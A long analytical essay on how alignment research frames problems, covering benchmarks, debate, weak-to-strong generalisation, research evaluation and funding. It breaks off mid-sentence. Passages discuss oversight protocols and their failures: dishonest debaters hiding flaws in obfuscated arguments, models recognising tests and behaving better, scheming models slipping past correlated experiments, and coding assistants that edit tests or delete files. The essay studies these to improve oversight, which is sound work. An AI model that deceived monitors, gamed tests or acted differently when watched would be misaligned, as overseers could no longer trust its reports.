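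One of their stories also complicates Wentworth's picture of the drunk under the streetlight. In 2017 Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht accepted an award at a leading machine learning conference and used their speech to compare deep learning to alchemy. LeCun replied furiously that people who stick to a method because they can prove theorems about it, and ignore others that work better, are looking for their keys under a streetlight. Theorists, like experimenters, can choose work because it is convenient, and neither group's training obviously prevents this.

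### Two complaints from inside machine learning

Two position papers at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main venues, argue that machine learning depends too much on scores.

Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *Position: Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research*, complains that a higher score often explains nothing. If a team changes the data, the network and the training method together, the changes may partly cancel out, and nobody learns which one mattered. He wants researchers to start from an idea about how a system works, derive a "signature" that should be visible if the idea is right, and design an experiment to look for it.

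One of his examples is a training method called mixup. The researcher blends two pictures, say 70% cat and 30% dog, and labels the blend in the same proportions. This is meant to make the network behave more smoothly between its training examples. If so, its output should change in roughly a straight line as the blend moves from all cat to all dog, and it should be less likely to memorise wrong labels. A researcher can check both predictions without beating a benchmark record. She should also say in advance where the pattern ought to weaken or disappear.

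A student who followed this advice would practise several steps of problem formulation, particularly choosing a setting and deciding what evidence counts, but would get less practice in choosing which concern is worth developing an idea for. Diaz-Rodriguez takes all his main examples from well-known machine learning research, and says that much of the field's most insightful work already follows this pattern. He complains that reviewers and publishing norms favour large systems and record scores. This complaint is closer to Holtman's point about incentives than to a claim that machine learning researchers lack the skill.

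In *Position: There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See*, Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) are more worried about ideas whose value appears late. Jaw bones in the ancestors of mammals later became part of the middle ear, a change of function that biologists call exaptation. Similarly, engineers designed graphics cards for video games long before anyone used them to train AlexNet. People can find a second use for an idea only if it survives long enough. Lotfi and colleagues argue that benchmarks put such ideas at a disadvantage, because a researcher who departs from the dominant approach has to compete with methods that other people have tuned for years.

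They also quote Recht's reply to Donoho, who had praised how quickly researchers can build on one another's work when they share data, code and challenges. Recht compared machine learning to a genetic algorithm that "fixates on goals where hill climbing is possible", meaning goals that people can approach by many small improvements, and ignores other goals.

Lotfi and colleagues' historical cases are less conclusive than the mechanism. Researchers tried neural networks for translation in 1997, but statistical methods dominated until the mid-2010s. Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks eventually proved better on benchmarks, and that they became competitive only after computers, data and training methods had improved. It is therefore hard to know how much benchmarks contributed to the delay.

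They also discuss the 2014 paper by Ian Goodfellow and colleagues on generative adversarial networks, in which one network makes images and another tries to distinguish them from real ones. Goodfellow and his colleagues did not claim to make better images than existing methods, and one reviewer thought the paper might not be strong enough. But the conference accepted it, and it became one of the most cited papers in machine learning. The paper seems to have come close to being penalized for not beating existing methods, but it wasn't. Ideas that were rejected or abandoned for that reason would leave few traces, so one would expect the known cases to be those that survived.

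Benchmarks have also helped unfashionable ideas. Linguists looked down on BBN's statistical model, and many machine learning researchers looked down on neural networks, until each won a contest. A clear score lets an outsider win an argument against people with more prestige, but only if her idea already works well on the task they chose.

Lotfi and colleagues propose, among other remedies, training researchers to question the field's rules for selecting work as well as to succeed under them. They evidently think current training does too little of this. One of them, Peter Norvig, co-wrote the textbook that Burfoot criticised, so the opinion comes from people who know the training well.

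### The people who make and repair benchmarks

Machine learning researchers made most of the famous benchmarks. In the 1980s David Aha, then a graduate student, set up the UCI repository, which made datasets widely available for comparing learning methods. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes how treating datasets as benchmarks then became central to the field. Li's team decided that recognising a great variety of everyday objects was a better problem than those posed by the small image sets people were using. Chollet, the engineer who said the field had no theory, proposed his own definition of intelligence in 2019 and designed a set of visual puzzles, ARC, to test it.

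Some machine learning researchers have also defended benchmarks in detail. Moritz Hardt, in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". Statisticians advised keeping test data locked away, since anyone who uses it repeatedly may fit a method to its quirks, but machine learning researchers published it online. Hardt accepts much of the ethical case against benchmarks and considers the scientific case for them far from clear, but he thinks they undeniably drove progress. His asking why such a careless procedure worked goes beyond trying to raise a score somebody else has chosen.

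The recent history of SWE-bench shows in more detail what it takes to maintain a benchmark. SWE-bench tests whether a model can repair real software. The model gets the code and a description of a fault, and its repair has to pass tests it has not been shown. In August 2024, OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 of these tasks intended to avoid problems that had made some of the original tasks impossible. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* said that companies had widely used the selection to report the progress of new models, and recommended that they stop.

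OpenAI's staff had audited 138 tasks that models often failed, or 27.6% of the benchmark. According to Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, and the news site The Decoder, at least 59.4% of the audited tasks had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 tasks, or a sixth of the whole benchmark. The percentage would probably be lower for the remaining tasks, since the auditors had picked difficult ones. The auditors also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. A model could therefore fail after writing a correct repair, or pass because it had memorized the answer, and a small rise in its score might show only that it had memorized more answers.

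OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement. Scale AI had released it with 731 public tasks in four programming languages, while the old benchmark used only Python. The Center for AI Safety also announced in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that it was switching. OpenAI later reported that the best models' pass rate on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and that it had audited this benchmark too.

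The auditors of SWE-bench Verified were doing problem formulation when they asked which apparent failures and successes were not real. Their work is good evidence against a strong version of premise 5, on which people trained in machine learning cannot criticise a metric. But developers had already been quoting the scores for a year and a half, and the replacement kept the original definition of the problem, in which a good repair is one that passes the tests. Campolo observes that engineers usually respond to a worn-out benchmark by designing a harder one. A new set of tasks of the same kind does not show whether a higher score means that a software team would be better off, which is a question for the last step of problem formulation.

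### Whether alignment differs in kind, in degree or in who does what

Lotfi and colleagues believe the difference is one of kind. For most of the field's history, they write, AI researchers asked whether machines can behave intelligently. Now they also ask whether machines can do so while remaining aligned, interpretable and safe. Lotfi and colleagues think the old question had a true answer that didn't depend on who evaluated it, whereas people have to deliberate to decide what "aligned" should mean.

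The history of AI makes this contrast less sharp. McCarthy, Minsky and their rivals could not agree on what intelligence was either. DARPA's managers left that question unanswered and replaced it with ones that anyone could check against a recording, such as which words a speaker had said. Alignment researchers do something similar when they give a model a hidden goal and test whether colleagues can find it, or when they write safety benchmarks.

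The more important difference is how well people can check the replacement against the thing it stands for. OpenAI's auditors could find the faulty tests because a programmer can read a rejected repair and see that it works. When an AI system reports on work that people cannot follow, they may not be able to recognise an honest answer, and so cannot discover that the test rejects honest answers. Unlike AlexNet, a newer model may also behave better because it has detected the test, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 may have done.

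These difficulties come in degrees. Checking whether a coding assistant deletes files without permission is about as easy as reading a transcript. Many ordinary machine learning problems, such as deciding whether a summary is good, are harder. If there are alignment problems whose solutions people could not recognise even after seeing them, those problems could fairly be called "different in kind". Benson-Tilsen's core problems may be among them, but the label does not fit the whole field.

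People in the field differ mainly in their roles. DARPA's managers, Li's team and the designers of SWE-bench formulated problems that many others could then work on, and the field moved quickly with this division of labour. Most people trained in machine learning have probably had much more practice working on such problems than formulating them. Premise 5 therefore plausibly describes the usual job, but it doesn't describe everyone in the field. An alignment team that wants someone to frame problems would learn more by asking a candidate whether she has ever designed a benchmark, or argued for abandoning one, than by looking at the subject of her doctorate.

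## How settled the problems, metrics and exemplars are in each alignment subfield

How much work an alignment team has to do to frame its problem depends on its subfield. A team that wants a coding assistant to stop editing tests can immediately count how often it does so, but a team that wants to know what it means for a system to have a goal doesn't yet have anything to measure. Subfields differ in whether researchers who disagree about methods still describe the same problem, whether they accept the same measurement as showing that one result is better than another, and whether newcomers learn from a problem that everyone in the subfield recognises as solved.

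| Subfield | Shared problem | Shared metric | Shared exemplar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training against measurable failures | Yes, for each named failure | Yes, how often the failure occurs | Yes, training on human preferences |
| Scalable oversight | Mostly | Several, which measure different things | Yes, but theorists and experimenters have different ones |
| Interpretability | Partly | Disputed | Yes, sparse dictionaries, with serious anomalies |
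| Agent foundations | Only in outline | No | Within particular schools |
| Forecasting risks from future systems | No | Only for questions with an early answer | Borrowed from other fields |

These answers are based on published work rather than a survey, so people in each subfield might dispute some of them. A subfield can get a "yes" even if solving its problem would not matter.

### Training against failures that people can count

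Post-training turns a model that predicts text into an assistant. Its best-known exemplar is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they prefer. Developers then train the assistant to give answers that the reward model rates highly. Paul Christiano and colleagues used the method in 2017 on simulated robots and video games. Other researchers modeled new problems on this solved one, first writing summaries and then following instructions, as Bernoulli modeled the flow of water from a tank on Huygens's pendulum.

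Researchers can choose a failure, such as flattering the user, and count how often it occurs before and after a change in training. If the failure is too rare to study, they can build a model that has it, called a model organism. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, quoted in Transformer, wrote that model organisms give researchers "a testing ground for iteration". Researchers know which failure they put in, so they can check whether a treatment removes it.

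Different groups now work on recognisably the same puzzles. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) examines an extra training stage meant to help good behaviour carry over to new situations. It cites work on this method from both OpenAI and Anthropic, and the title of OpenAI's work is a question about how far the method generalises.

Researchers agree less about which failures matter. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* sorted 6,442 conference papers by their keywords and found that 83% of co-author links joined people from the same community, either safety or ethics. Safety researchers often trace a failure to a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers trace it to institutions and data that reproduce old injustices. The two communities overlap more in subject matter than in collaboration, since about half of the authors with two or more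 papers had matched keywords from both lists. Both communities could accept that a model flatters people less often than before, but they might disagree about whether this was important progress on alignment.

### Scalable oversight and the theory of debate

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) quotes two definitions of scalable oversight. In 2016 Dario Amodei and colleagues described it as making effective use of a limited amount of human oversight. In 2022 Samuel Bowman and colleagues described it as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. Hiring more reviewers would help with a shortage of attention but not a shortage of ability, and most later work has been about ability. *Comprehension Audits* reports finding no literature on how people could keep up with large volumes of AI output, and no documented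 case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production.

Debate is the subfield's main theoretical exemplar. Suppose two AI systems disagree about whether a million-line program contains a back door. One points to a file, the other defends it, and they narrow the dispute to a single line that a person can read. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues turned this idea into a mathematical problem in 2018. They modelled the judge as a program whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the question, and assumed the debaters could compute anything.

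*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) explains that the debater who proposes an answer then has a winning strategy exactly when the answer is correct. If the number of rounds can grow in the same limited way as the judge's running time, the judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

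In 2020 Beth Barnes described the obfuscated arguments problem, in which a dishonest debater can quickly produce a long argument containing a mistake that the opponent may have no efficient way to find. Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues addressed this in 2025 with a protocol for problems that break into smaller ones in a sufficiently stable way, but its guarantee held only on average over the questions and for a weaker kind of equilibrium than in earlier work. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Its guarantee holds for every question in the class, and each debater has a strategy that is best whatever the opponent does.

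Of the alignment research examined here, this work is closest to Kuhn's normal science. Someone who knows the earlier results can tell what the new protocol adds without knowing who designed it. Shimi found he could not do this with Alignment Forum posts. The difference is partly because the theorists borrowed their standards from complexity theory, the field Shimi was comparing alignment with.

Debate researchers still disagree about how well the mathematical problem represents the practical one. Training may never find a winning strategy even if one exists, and *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* argues that learning should be central to the subject. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that a debater could argue honestly while using the transcript to disclose information that it should not. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) questions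 the assumption, made by debate and related protocols, that one person can give a clear, correct verdict on each small question. One such question might be how much an experiment on a model organism reveals about whether a new AI agent is scheming, and experts could easily disagree about that.

Experimenters instead measure the judge's accuracy. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises three studies that compared debate with "consultancy", in which a single model argues for an answer and takes the judge's questions. Judges were less accurate with consultancy than with debate when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Human judges made many errors because the consultant obscured the evidence they needed. Experimenters can calculate accuracy only on questions whose answers they already know, so the experiments show whether debate helps a judge who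 knows less than the experimenter, but not what happens when nobody can check the answer. A protocol with a stronger theorem does not necessarily make judges more accurate, and researchers have no common scale for weighing theorems against accuracy results.

### Weak-to-strong generalisation as a worked formulation

People cannot yet test directly how well they would supervise systems much smarter than themselves, because nobody has such systems. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) studied a substitute problem, using a small language model in place of the human supervisor and a large one in place of the superhuman system.

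"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" addresses the concern that people would give a very capable model incomplete or mistaken training labels. It studies what a strong model learns from such labels. The model might copy the supervisor's mistakes, or it might use the labels as hints about a task it already understood from its earlier training on text.

The experiment has three parts. The researchers first train the small model on correct labels and measure its accuracy, which gives the weak score. The small model then labels new examples, with some mistakes, and the large model trains on those labels. Its accuracy is the weak-to-strong score. Finally, the researchers train another copy of the large model on correct labels to find the strong ceiling, an estimate of how well the model could do with perfect supervision. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is:

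PGR = (weak-to-strong score − weak score) / (strong ceiling − weak score)

Suppose the small model scores 60, the large model trained on its labels scores 75, and the ceiling is 90. Then PGR = (75 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 15/30 = 0.5, so the large model has recovered half of the gap. A PGR of 0 means that it did no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means that it reached the ceiling despite the bad labels. PGR is negative if the large model does worse than its supervisor, so a score of 54 would give −0.2. A high PGR can correspond to a small improvement when the gap is small, since a gain of three points recovers 10% of a 30-point gap but 60% of a five-point gap.

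Burns and colleagues tried this with models from the GPT-4 family on 22 language tasks, on chess puzzles and on predicting which answers people would prefer. The large models almost always outperformed their supervisors. On the language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when it learned from a GPT-2-level model. Adding a training term that rewarded the large model for confident predictions, even when they contradicted the labels, raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and the largest student.

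The method did not work well on every task. On chess puzzles, PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors, though it improved when the researchers passed the labels through models of intermediate size. PGR was usually only about 10% for predicting human preferences, which is the task closest to alignment practice because developers use such predictions to train assistants.

The experiments also revealed a way to get a misleadingly high PGR. When the gap between the models was large, the student often improved at first and then got worse as it learned its supervisor's mistakes. Stopping training at the best moment would raise PGR, but finding that moment required the correct labels, which a person supervising a superhuman system would not have. The researchers called using the labels this way "cheating" and did not count it as a valid method. They also did not use GPT-4 or about half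 of the language tasks while developing their methods.

### How the setup differs from the real problem

Burns and colleagues named two main differences between their experiment and human supervision of future models. One is that future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think, because they learn from human text. The large models in the experiment had no comparable practice at predicting small models, and the larger they were, the less they agreed with their supervisors' errors. Copying a human supervisor may therefore be easier to learn than copying GPT-2, and training may be more likely to produce it. The vault experiment was meant to catch this failure, in which a model reports what its supervisor would believe.

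The other difference is that people had already written about many of the test tasks online. GPT-4's training data probably included correct answers to similar questions, but nobody will have written down information that only a superhuman model could provide. In a small check on this problem, Burns and colleagues used AlexNet to supervise a newer image model trained on unlabeled pictures. The newer model still did much better than AlexNet, so the effect does not depend entirely on having seen people's answers. But it had learned from ordinary pictures, which people can label well.

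Burns and colleagues proposed further checks, such as having eight- or nine-year-olds supervise the best current models to see whether the results look similar. They also wanted to know whether a reward model with a high PGR would hold up when another model was optimized against it. They had worked through most of the steps of problem formulation, but admitted that they had no complete answer to what would convince them they had solved the problem, and said that benchmark scores alone would not be enough.

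Most of the people who invented this task, defined its metric and listed reasons to doubt that metric came from machine learning, and one of them, Ilya Sutskever, had helped to build AlexNet. This is hard to reconcile with a strong version of premise 5, which says that a machine learning background leaves people unable to frame alignment problems.

### What later researchers did with it

Many researchers took up the setup. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) cites applications to images and reasoning, combinations with debate, and tests of what happens when the data contain misleading patterns. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), which calls the whole approach a paradigm, derives limits on the student's errors from the supervisor's quality and the training goal. It also warns against training the student for too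 long, which fits the decline that Burns and colleagues observed. Weak-to-strong generalisation is an exemplar in Kuhn's sense, since it gave other researchers puzzles, a method and a standard for judging answers.

Not all later papers on weak-to-strong generalization have kept its original metric, performance gap recovered (PGR), which compares the student with its supervisor and its ceiling. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) uses the same kind of training but measures how much the strong model itself gains, because it studies how that gain relates to the similarity between the two models. The two metrics can give different results, since a student could improve a great deal through training and still finish below its supervisor.

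A more serious criticism is that the supervisor in the original experiments labelled the same kind of data it had been trained on. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) trained the supervisor on one kind of data and had it label another. In 11 of 19 tests with corrupted images, the student did worse than its supervisor, so its PGR was negative. This version is arguably closer to the real problem, because people supervising a superhuman system would often be judging things unlike anything they had seen before.

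Some of the later work has little to do with supervision. *CritICL* (2026) uses the typical mistakes of a small model to choose critiques that help a larger model answer reasoning questions. Its controls are careful, and the benefit shrank when the researchers shuffled the labels that matched critiques to mistakes. But its purpose is to improve the larger model's reasoning, which someone could do very well without learning how people might control that model. AI agents can now raise PGR too, which makes it more urgent to work out what a higher PGR shows.

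Jan Leike, who co-wrote the paper and now leads an alignment science team at Anthropic, told Transformer in 2026 that researchers were still doing alignment "on easy mode" because their models were not really superhuman. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which works on AI control, said that basic oversight methods had worked better than he expected, but that a lot would start to break once models were far more capable than people. These remarks show that people close to the work regard it as an untested assumption that weak-to-strong results will carry over to superhuman models, though they don't show that the assumption is false.

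### When the definition is the result

Interpretability researchers have run many experiments and published a list of open problems, but after two waves of work they still lack a definition of a feature that they could use to decide which scores to trust. Theorists in agent foundations often start by trying to define a concept and never develop a way to score results. Logical induction, which Shimi used as an example, shows how the search for a definition can succeed.

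Ordinary probability theory assumes that anyone who accepts the axioms of arithmetic also knows everything that follows from them. The probability that the trillionth digit of pi is a 7 must therefore be 0 or 1. A sensible person who has not calculated the digit would say about 10%. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, most of them at MIRI, wanted a definition of good reasoning that allowed this answer.

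Garrabrant and colleagues treated probabilities as prices. If a ticket pays one dollar when someone proves a mathematical claim, a price of 10 cents represents a probability of 10%. The prices change each day as the reasoner has more time to think. The researchers defined good prices as ones that don't let any trader with a reasonably fast strategy make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. If tickets for "this digit is a 7" kept selling for 30 cents, digit after digit, a trader could make such profits by selling them. The prices must therefore settle near 10 cents for digits that are too hard to calculate in time.

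The researchers proved that a program can produce such prices, and that several other properties people had wanted from a theory of this kind follow from the same definition. The program's purpose is to show that the definition can be satisfied. It is much too slow to use and would not beat its rivals on any benchmark. A critic can accept every proof and still reject the definition because it guarantees good behaviour only in the long run and little about any particular day. Anyone who has to rely on an AI system this year might consider that a serious fault.

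Caspar Oesterheld, Abram Demski and Vincent Conitzer later drew on this example to develop a related theory of how an agent with limited computing power should make decisions. So agent foundations has exemplars, but only small groups of researchers follow them. A researcher who thinks the main problem is to define a goal, or to explain what makes a bacterium an agent, doesn't have to use prices and traders, and a successful proof about them won't change her mind about which problem matters.

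### Forecasting risks from systems that do not exist

Forecasts about advanced AI are hard to compare because they often concern different events. Transformer reported David Dalrymple's estimate of a 5–8% chance of human extinction if alignment makes no further progress. The same article reported Greenblatt's view that misalignment risk could fall to 7% if governments coordinated and people invested heavily in safety. Amodei put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%.

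Forecasters have good scoring rules for questions that resolve soon. They also have a well-developed method for harder questions, which *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* recommends when evidence is thin. Experts answer some questions whose answers are already known, and those who do well get more weight on the harder questions. But an expert who predicts next year's models well may have no special insight into systems that can deceive their testers.

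*Automated alignment is harder than you think* describes what can go wrong when people combine evidence into an overall safety assessment. Suppose three experiments each have a 10% chance of missing a scheming model. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss it one time in a thousand. If each experiment fails because the model recognises that it is in a test, all three could miss it one time in ten. Researchers who assume independence will be far too confident, and they have no record of past scheming models to show how often the mistakes coincide.

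### What alignment results have to show

In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (July 2026), Keivan Navaie of Lancaster University argues that the standards of mainstream AI research are wrong for claims about alignment. In his account, mainstream researchers show what a system can do and try to improve its average performance. Alignment researchers have to show that a system will not do certain things even when someone pushes it to, and they have to limit the worst outcomes, which may be rare, very harmful and partly caused by an adversary.

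A metric that everyone accepts can therefore be the wrong one. If 20 out of 10,000 programs are dangerous, a reviewer that approves all of them is right 99.8% of the time. PGR has the same limitation when researchers calculate it from average accuracy, since two students with a PGR of 0.5 may make very different mistakes. Aircraft certifiers set an explicit target for catastrophic failures, but Navaie acknowledges that alignment researchers cannot adopt the same number, because AI has no comparable record of failures and the systems keep changing.

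Navaie lists five dimensions on which mainstream practice falls short of what alignment needs: what researchers optimise against, how much evidence they disclose, whether anyone else verifies it, how they account for uncertainty, and whether the research culture rewards people for finding flaws. The argument for the two asymmetries is persuasive without a survey, but the claim that research falls short in these five ways needs data, and he provides little.

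One researcher coded ten alignment papers himself as a pilot for a larger study. Four reported worst-case or adversarial results. One met his standard for disclosure, and one met his standard for reporting results completely. Nine discussed their limitations substantively. He considers the most informative finding to be that none cited an independent check of its central claim.

The four papers with worst-case results were all about robustness or red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave), and none of the six on preference learning or interpretability had any. With so few papers this is only a hint, but it suggests that a single verdict on "alignment" would hide differences in standards between subfields. The finding on verification is harder to interpret, because a new result is usually published before other teams have had time to try replicating it. Korznikov and Chanin's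 tests of sparse dictionaries were independent checks of earlier claims, but someone reading only the original papers would miss them.

Navaie also scored eight influential papers from 0 to 2 on each of eight principles. A second person scored three of the papers and mostly agreed. For independent verification, Navaie's table gives averages of 0.75 for preference learning, 0 for red-teaming, and 1 for both interpretability and robustness, which contradicts his statement that the scores were near zero in every group. Outside verification may still have been scarce, because a 1 means strong internal checks without independent ones. Every paper scored 0 on uncertainty accounting, under a standard that requires a structured register of unknowns.

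Navaie coded no comparison group of mainstream papers, which is the larger gap in the evidence. Without one, the data cannot show that alignment researchers do worse than other AI researchers or that they inherited their habits from them. At most, the data suggest that some well-known alignment papers fall short of standards Navaie drew from safety engineering and open science. The wide variation in what the papers report gives premise 1 a little support, but the data don't test premise 5.

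### Restating alignment for other disciplines

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has tried to bring in standards from other fields more directly. In 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, which funds research on how to stop AI systems from taking dangerous actions even if they try to, and how to build systems that do not try. The institute's *Our priority research areas* divides these problems into questions for particular disciplines and advises readers to go straight to their own. The launch post, *The Alignment Project by UK AISI*, said the institute had chosen areas it thought the AI safety community underrated.

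The restated questions are much closer to puzzles. The UK AI Security Institute's *Computational Complexity Theory* invites complexity theorists to look for formal guarantees for oversight protocols, and for proofs that some guarantees are impossible. It compares the concepts it hopes for to entropy, which made information theory far more tractable. The institute also has a question for economists, who could work on it without first deciding what alignment is. The question is whether debate would have different equilibria if one modelled the debaters' limited rationality as something other than a shortage of computing power.

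The institute's agenda is most detailed on debate and scalable oversight. The launch post attributes this to the interests of the institute's staff and collaborators, and warns readers not to infer that these areas matter most. But newcomers are likely to start where the questions are clearest, so the fund could produce a version of the drift Wentworth described, towards the problems that are easiest to state.

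OpenAI contributed £5.6 million. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* quotes the company as hoping to support work that would matter "even if today's dominant methods turn out not to scale". The UK AI Security Institute received more than 800 applications from 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, in fields that include mathematics, learning theory and economics. The large number of applicants fits Holtman's suggestion that poor incentives keep people away, since many were willing to work on alignment once somebody offered them money and a question from their own field. Shortlisted applicants also worked with the institute's staff on their "theory of change", an account of how the project would help. They could not get this account from their own disciplines, because a complexity theorist, for example, is trained to judge whether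 a proof is correct but not whether it would make an AI system safer.

In February 2026 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced a second funding round for that summer. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, though the institute expects to offer other academic grants. The project has awarded over £27 million so far, and results are only beginning to appear. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, published in September 2026, acknowledges a grant from the project, but it reports the kind of language model training experiment that machine learning researchers already knew how to do. It therefore provides little evidence about whether economists or mathematicians can solve alignment problems in their own terms. The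 theory of debate, which predates the fund by years, is still the best evidence that translating alignment problems into another field's terms can produce cumulative work.

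## Whether framing problems is a separate skill in people

The UK AI Security Institute's staff wrote alignment questions for complexity theorists and economists to work on. This division of labour makes sense if people who are good at solving problems are often poor at formulating them. If the two abilities nearly always go together, the theorists may only have needed time and a reason to find such questions themselves. Premise 4 is that a person can have one ability without the other, and alignment researchers have supported it mostly with anecdotes.

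Suppose a hundred physics postdocs take two tests. In the first they solve stated problems, and in the second they turn a vague concern into a research question, which experts grade. If framing is a separate skill, the two scores should correlate only weakly. The framing score should also help predict who will do good research, even among postdocs with the same solving score. A course in framing should raise framing scores more than an equally long course in solving does.

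A weak correlation between framing and solving scores is evidence of a separate skill only if the framing scores also predict something worth knowing. If the experts graded the research questions at random, the framing scores would not correlate with solving, but they would not predict anyone's research either.

### Strategic and tactical research taste

Alignment researchers usually discuss framing as part of research taste, the judgement a researcher uses in decisions with no obvious way to find the right answer. *TastyBench*, a project on measuring the research taste of language models, divides it into two parts. Strategic taste is choosing what to work on, which includes noticing that an anomaly deserves investigation and knowing which problems matter. Tactical taste is choosing how to work on it, for example by designing an experiment that distinguishes two hypotheses.

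The researcher who tested a chatbot's honesty with company-spokesman scenarios used tactical taste when she dropped the questions on which its neutral answers varied. Her colleague used strategic taste when he decided that facts a supervisor cannot check were the more important problem. Problem formulation needs both kinds of taste, but premise 4 is most plausible for strategic taste. A doctoral student who works on benchmarks makes tactical decisions every day but may go years without having to choose a problem.

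### Art students and their still lifes

Psychologists have studied a similar ability, which they mostly call problem finding. Abdulla and Cramond (2019) counted at least 13 terms for it in 199 articles, and only a few of those articles tried to distinguish the terms.

In the best-known study, Jacob Getzels and Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi watched 31 art students draw in 1964. The psychologist Keith Sawyer, who later studied under Csikszentmihalyi, describes the study in *The 1960s Art School Experiment That Redefined Creativity*. Each student had an hour to choose from 27 objects, including a bunch of grapes, a steel gearshift and a glass prism, arrange them and draw them. About half chose quickly, sketched an outline and spent the rest of the hour finishing it. The others handled and rearranged the objects, erased and started again, in some cases for 50 minutes. A panel of art critics found the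 second group's drawings more original and better to look at.

Five years after the students graduated, the researchers traced 27 of them and asked about exhibitions, dealers, sales and jobs. The students who had explored more were doing much better as artists. Of the 11 who had explored least, eight had given up art altogether.

The follow-up is impressive because it measured success outside the laboratory, but the numbers are small. Abdulla (2016), in *A Systematic Review and a Meta-Analysis*, took four correlations between problem finding and creativity from Csikszentmihalyi and Getzels's 1971 paper on the drawings: 0.13, 0.25, 0.48 and 0.54. Only the two highest were clearly different from zero, and even for the highest, the plausible range ran from 0.23 to 0.75. When Bouchard and Drauden used a similar method in 1976, their correlations ranged from −0.45 to 0.65.

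The researchers also did not decide which students would explore. Students who cared more about art might have both spent longer on their arrangements and put up with more years of poverty. If so, teaching the others to explore would not have kept them in the profession. Research also carries a risk that an artist hardly faces when choosing a still life, which is that solving the chosen problem may do nothing for the original concern. The study is reasonable evidence that people given the same task differ in how much they work on the problem itself, and that this difference can persist or at least predict something years later. It is weaker evidence on whether good framers and good solvers are different people, because it compared two ways of making a drawing.

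### Correlations across forty studies

Abdulla combined 196 correlations from 40 studies with 6,649 participants, and later published the analysis with Paek and colleagues as *Problem Finding and Creativity* (2018). The average correlation between problem finding and creativity was 0.22, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.11 to 0.32. Squaring that average shows that the two measures share about 5% of their variation. When researchers measured creativity with tests of problem solving, which is the case that matters most for premise 4, the average correlation was 0.20, with an interval from 0.02 to 0.37.

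This looks like support for a separate skill. Part of the reason for the low figure is that psychological tests are unreliable, so that a person who takes one twice gets different scores. Unreliability lowers correlations in a predictable way:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test A × reliability of test B)

If both tests had a reliability of 0.6, which would be poor, an observed correlation of 0.20 would imply a true correlation of 0.20/0.6, or about 0.33. If the tests measured the same ability, the true correlation would be near 1.

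The individual correlations varied widely around this average, from −0.50 to 0.99, and Abdulla estimated that about 99% of the variation reflected real differences between studies rather than chance. The 0.99 came from a 1978 study by Frederiksen and Ward with 2,636 participants, about 40% of the total. It is implausibly high for tests of two different abilities, and another correlation from the same study was 0.06. Leaving out the 0.99 lowers the overall average from 0.22 to about 0.20. Another study supplied 40 of the 196 correlations, and a statistical check suggested that small studies with weak results might be missing.

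The problem-solving tests also don't quite fit premise 4. They came from research on creativity, where a good solution usually has to be original, so they may resemble problem finding more than a set of physics exercises would. Many of the participants were schoolchildren. The average correlation was 0.16 for tasks in science and mathematics and 0.36 for writing, but none of this shows how the two abilities are related in experienced researchers.

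A few researchers have compared well-defined and ill-defined problems more directly. In 1995 Gregory Schraw and colleagues gave students problems of both kinds and found that scores on one kind did little to predict scores on the other. In 2003 Namsoo Shin, David Jonassen and Steven McGee tested ninth-graders at the end of an astronomy course. Knowledge of astronomy and skill at justifying an answer predicted success on both kinds of problem. Attitudes to science and the ability to monitor one's own thinking predicted success only on the ill-defined ones. One would expect this pattern if ill-defined problems required everything that well-defined ones do, plus something more.

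Abdulla's collection also includes a study by Ching in which undergraduates had to represent ill-structured problems as well as solve them. It contributed seven correlations, all positive but none higher than 0.31. In another study from the collection, Lee and Cho examined how problem finding depends on the amount of structure in a situation, and their two correlations were −0.17 and 0.47. Because these results differ so much, the choice of task may matter as much as the people. In all these studies, someone other than the participants picked the topic, so the studies tested at most some of the steps of problem formulation and never the choice of which concern to work on.

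### The research taste test at MATS

MATS, the training programme whose scholars came up in the dispute over Wentworth's post-mortem, collected data on people much closer to alignment research. About 2,200 people applied to its summer 2026 cohort. An analysis of the selection process, posted online that May (MATS, 2026), names no author but refers to "our composite", so MATS staff probably wrote it.

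Language models graded each application, and for people who wanted to do experimental research MATS combined the grades into a composite score:

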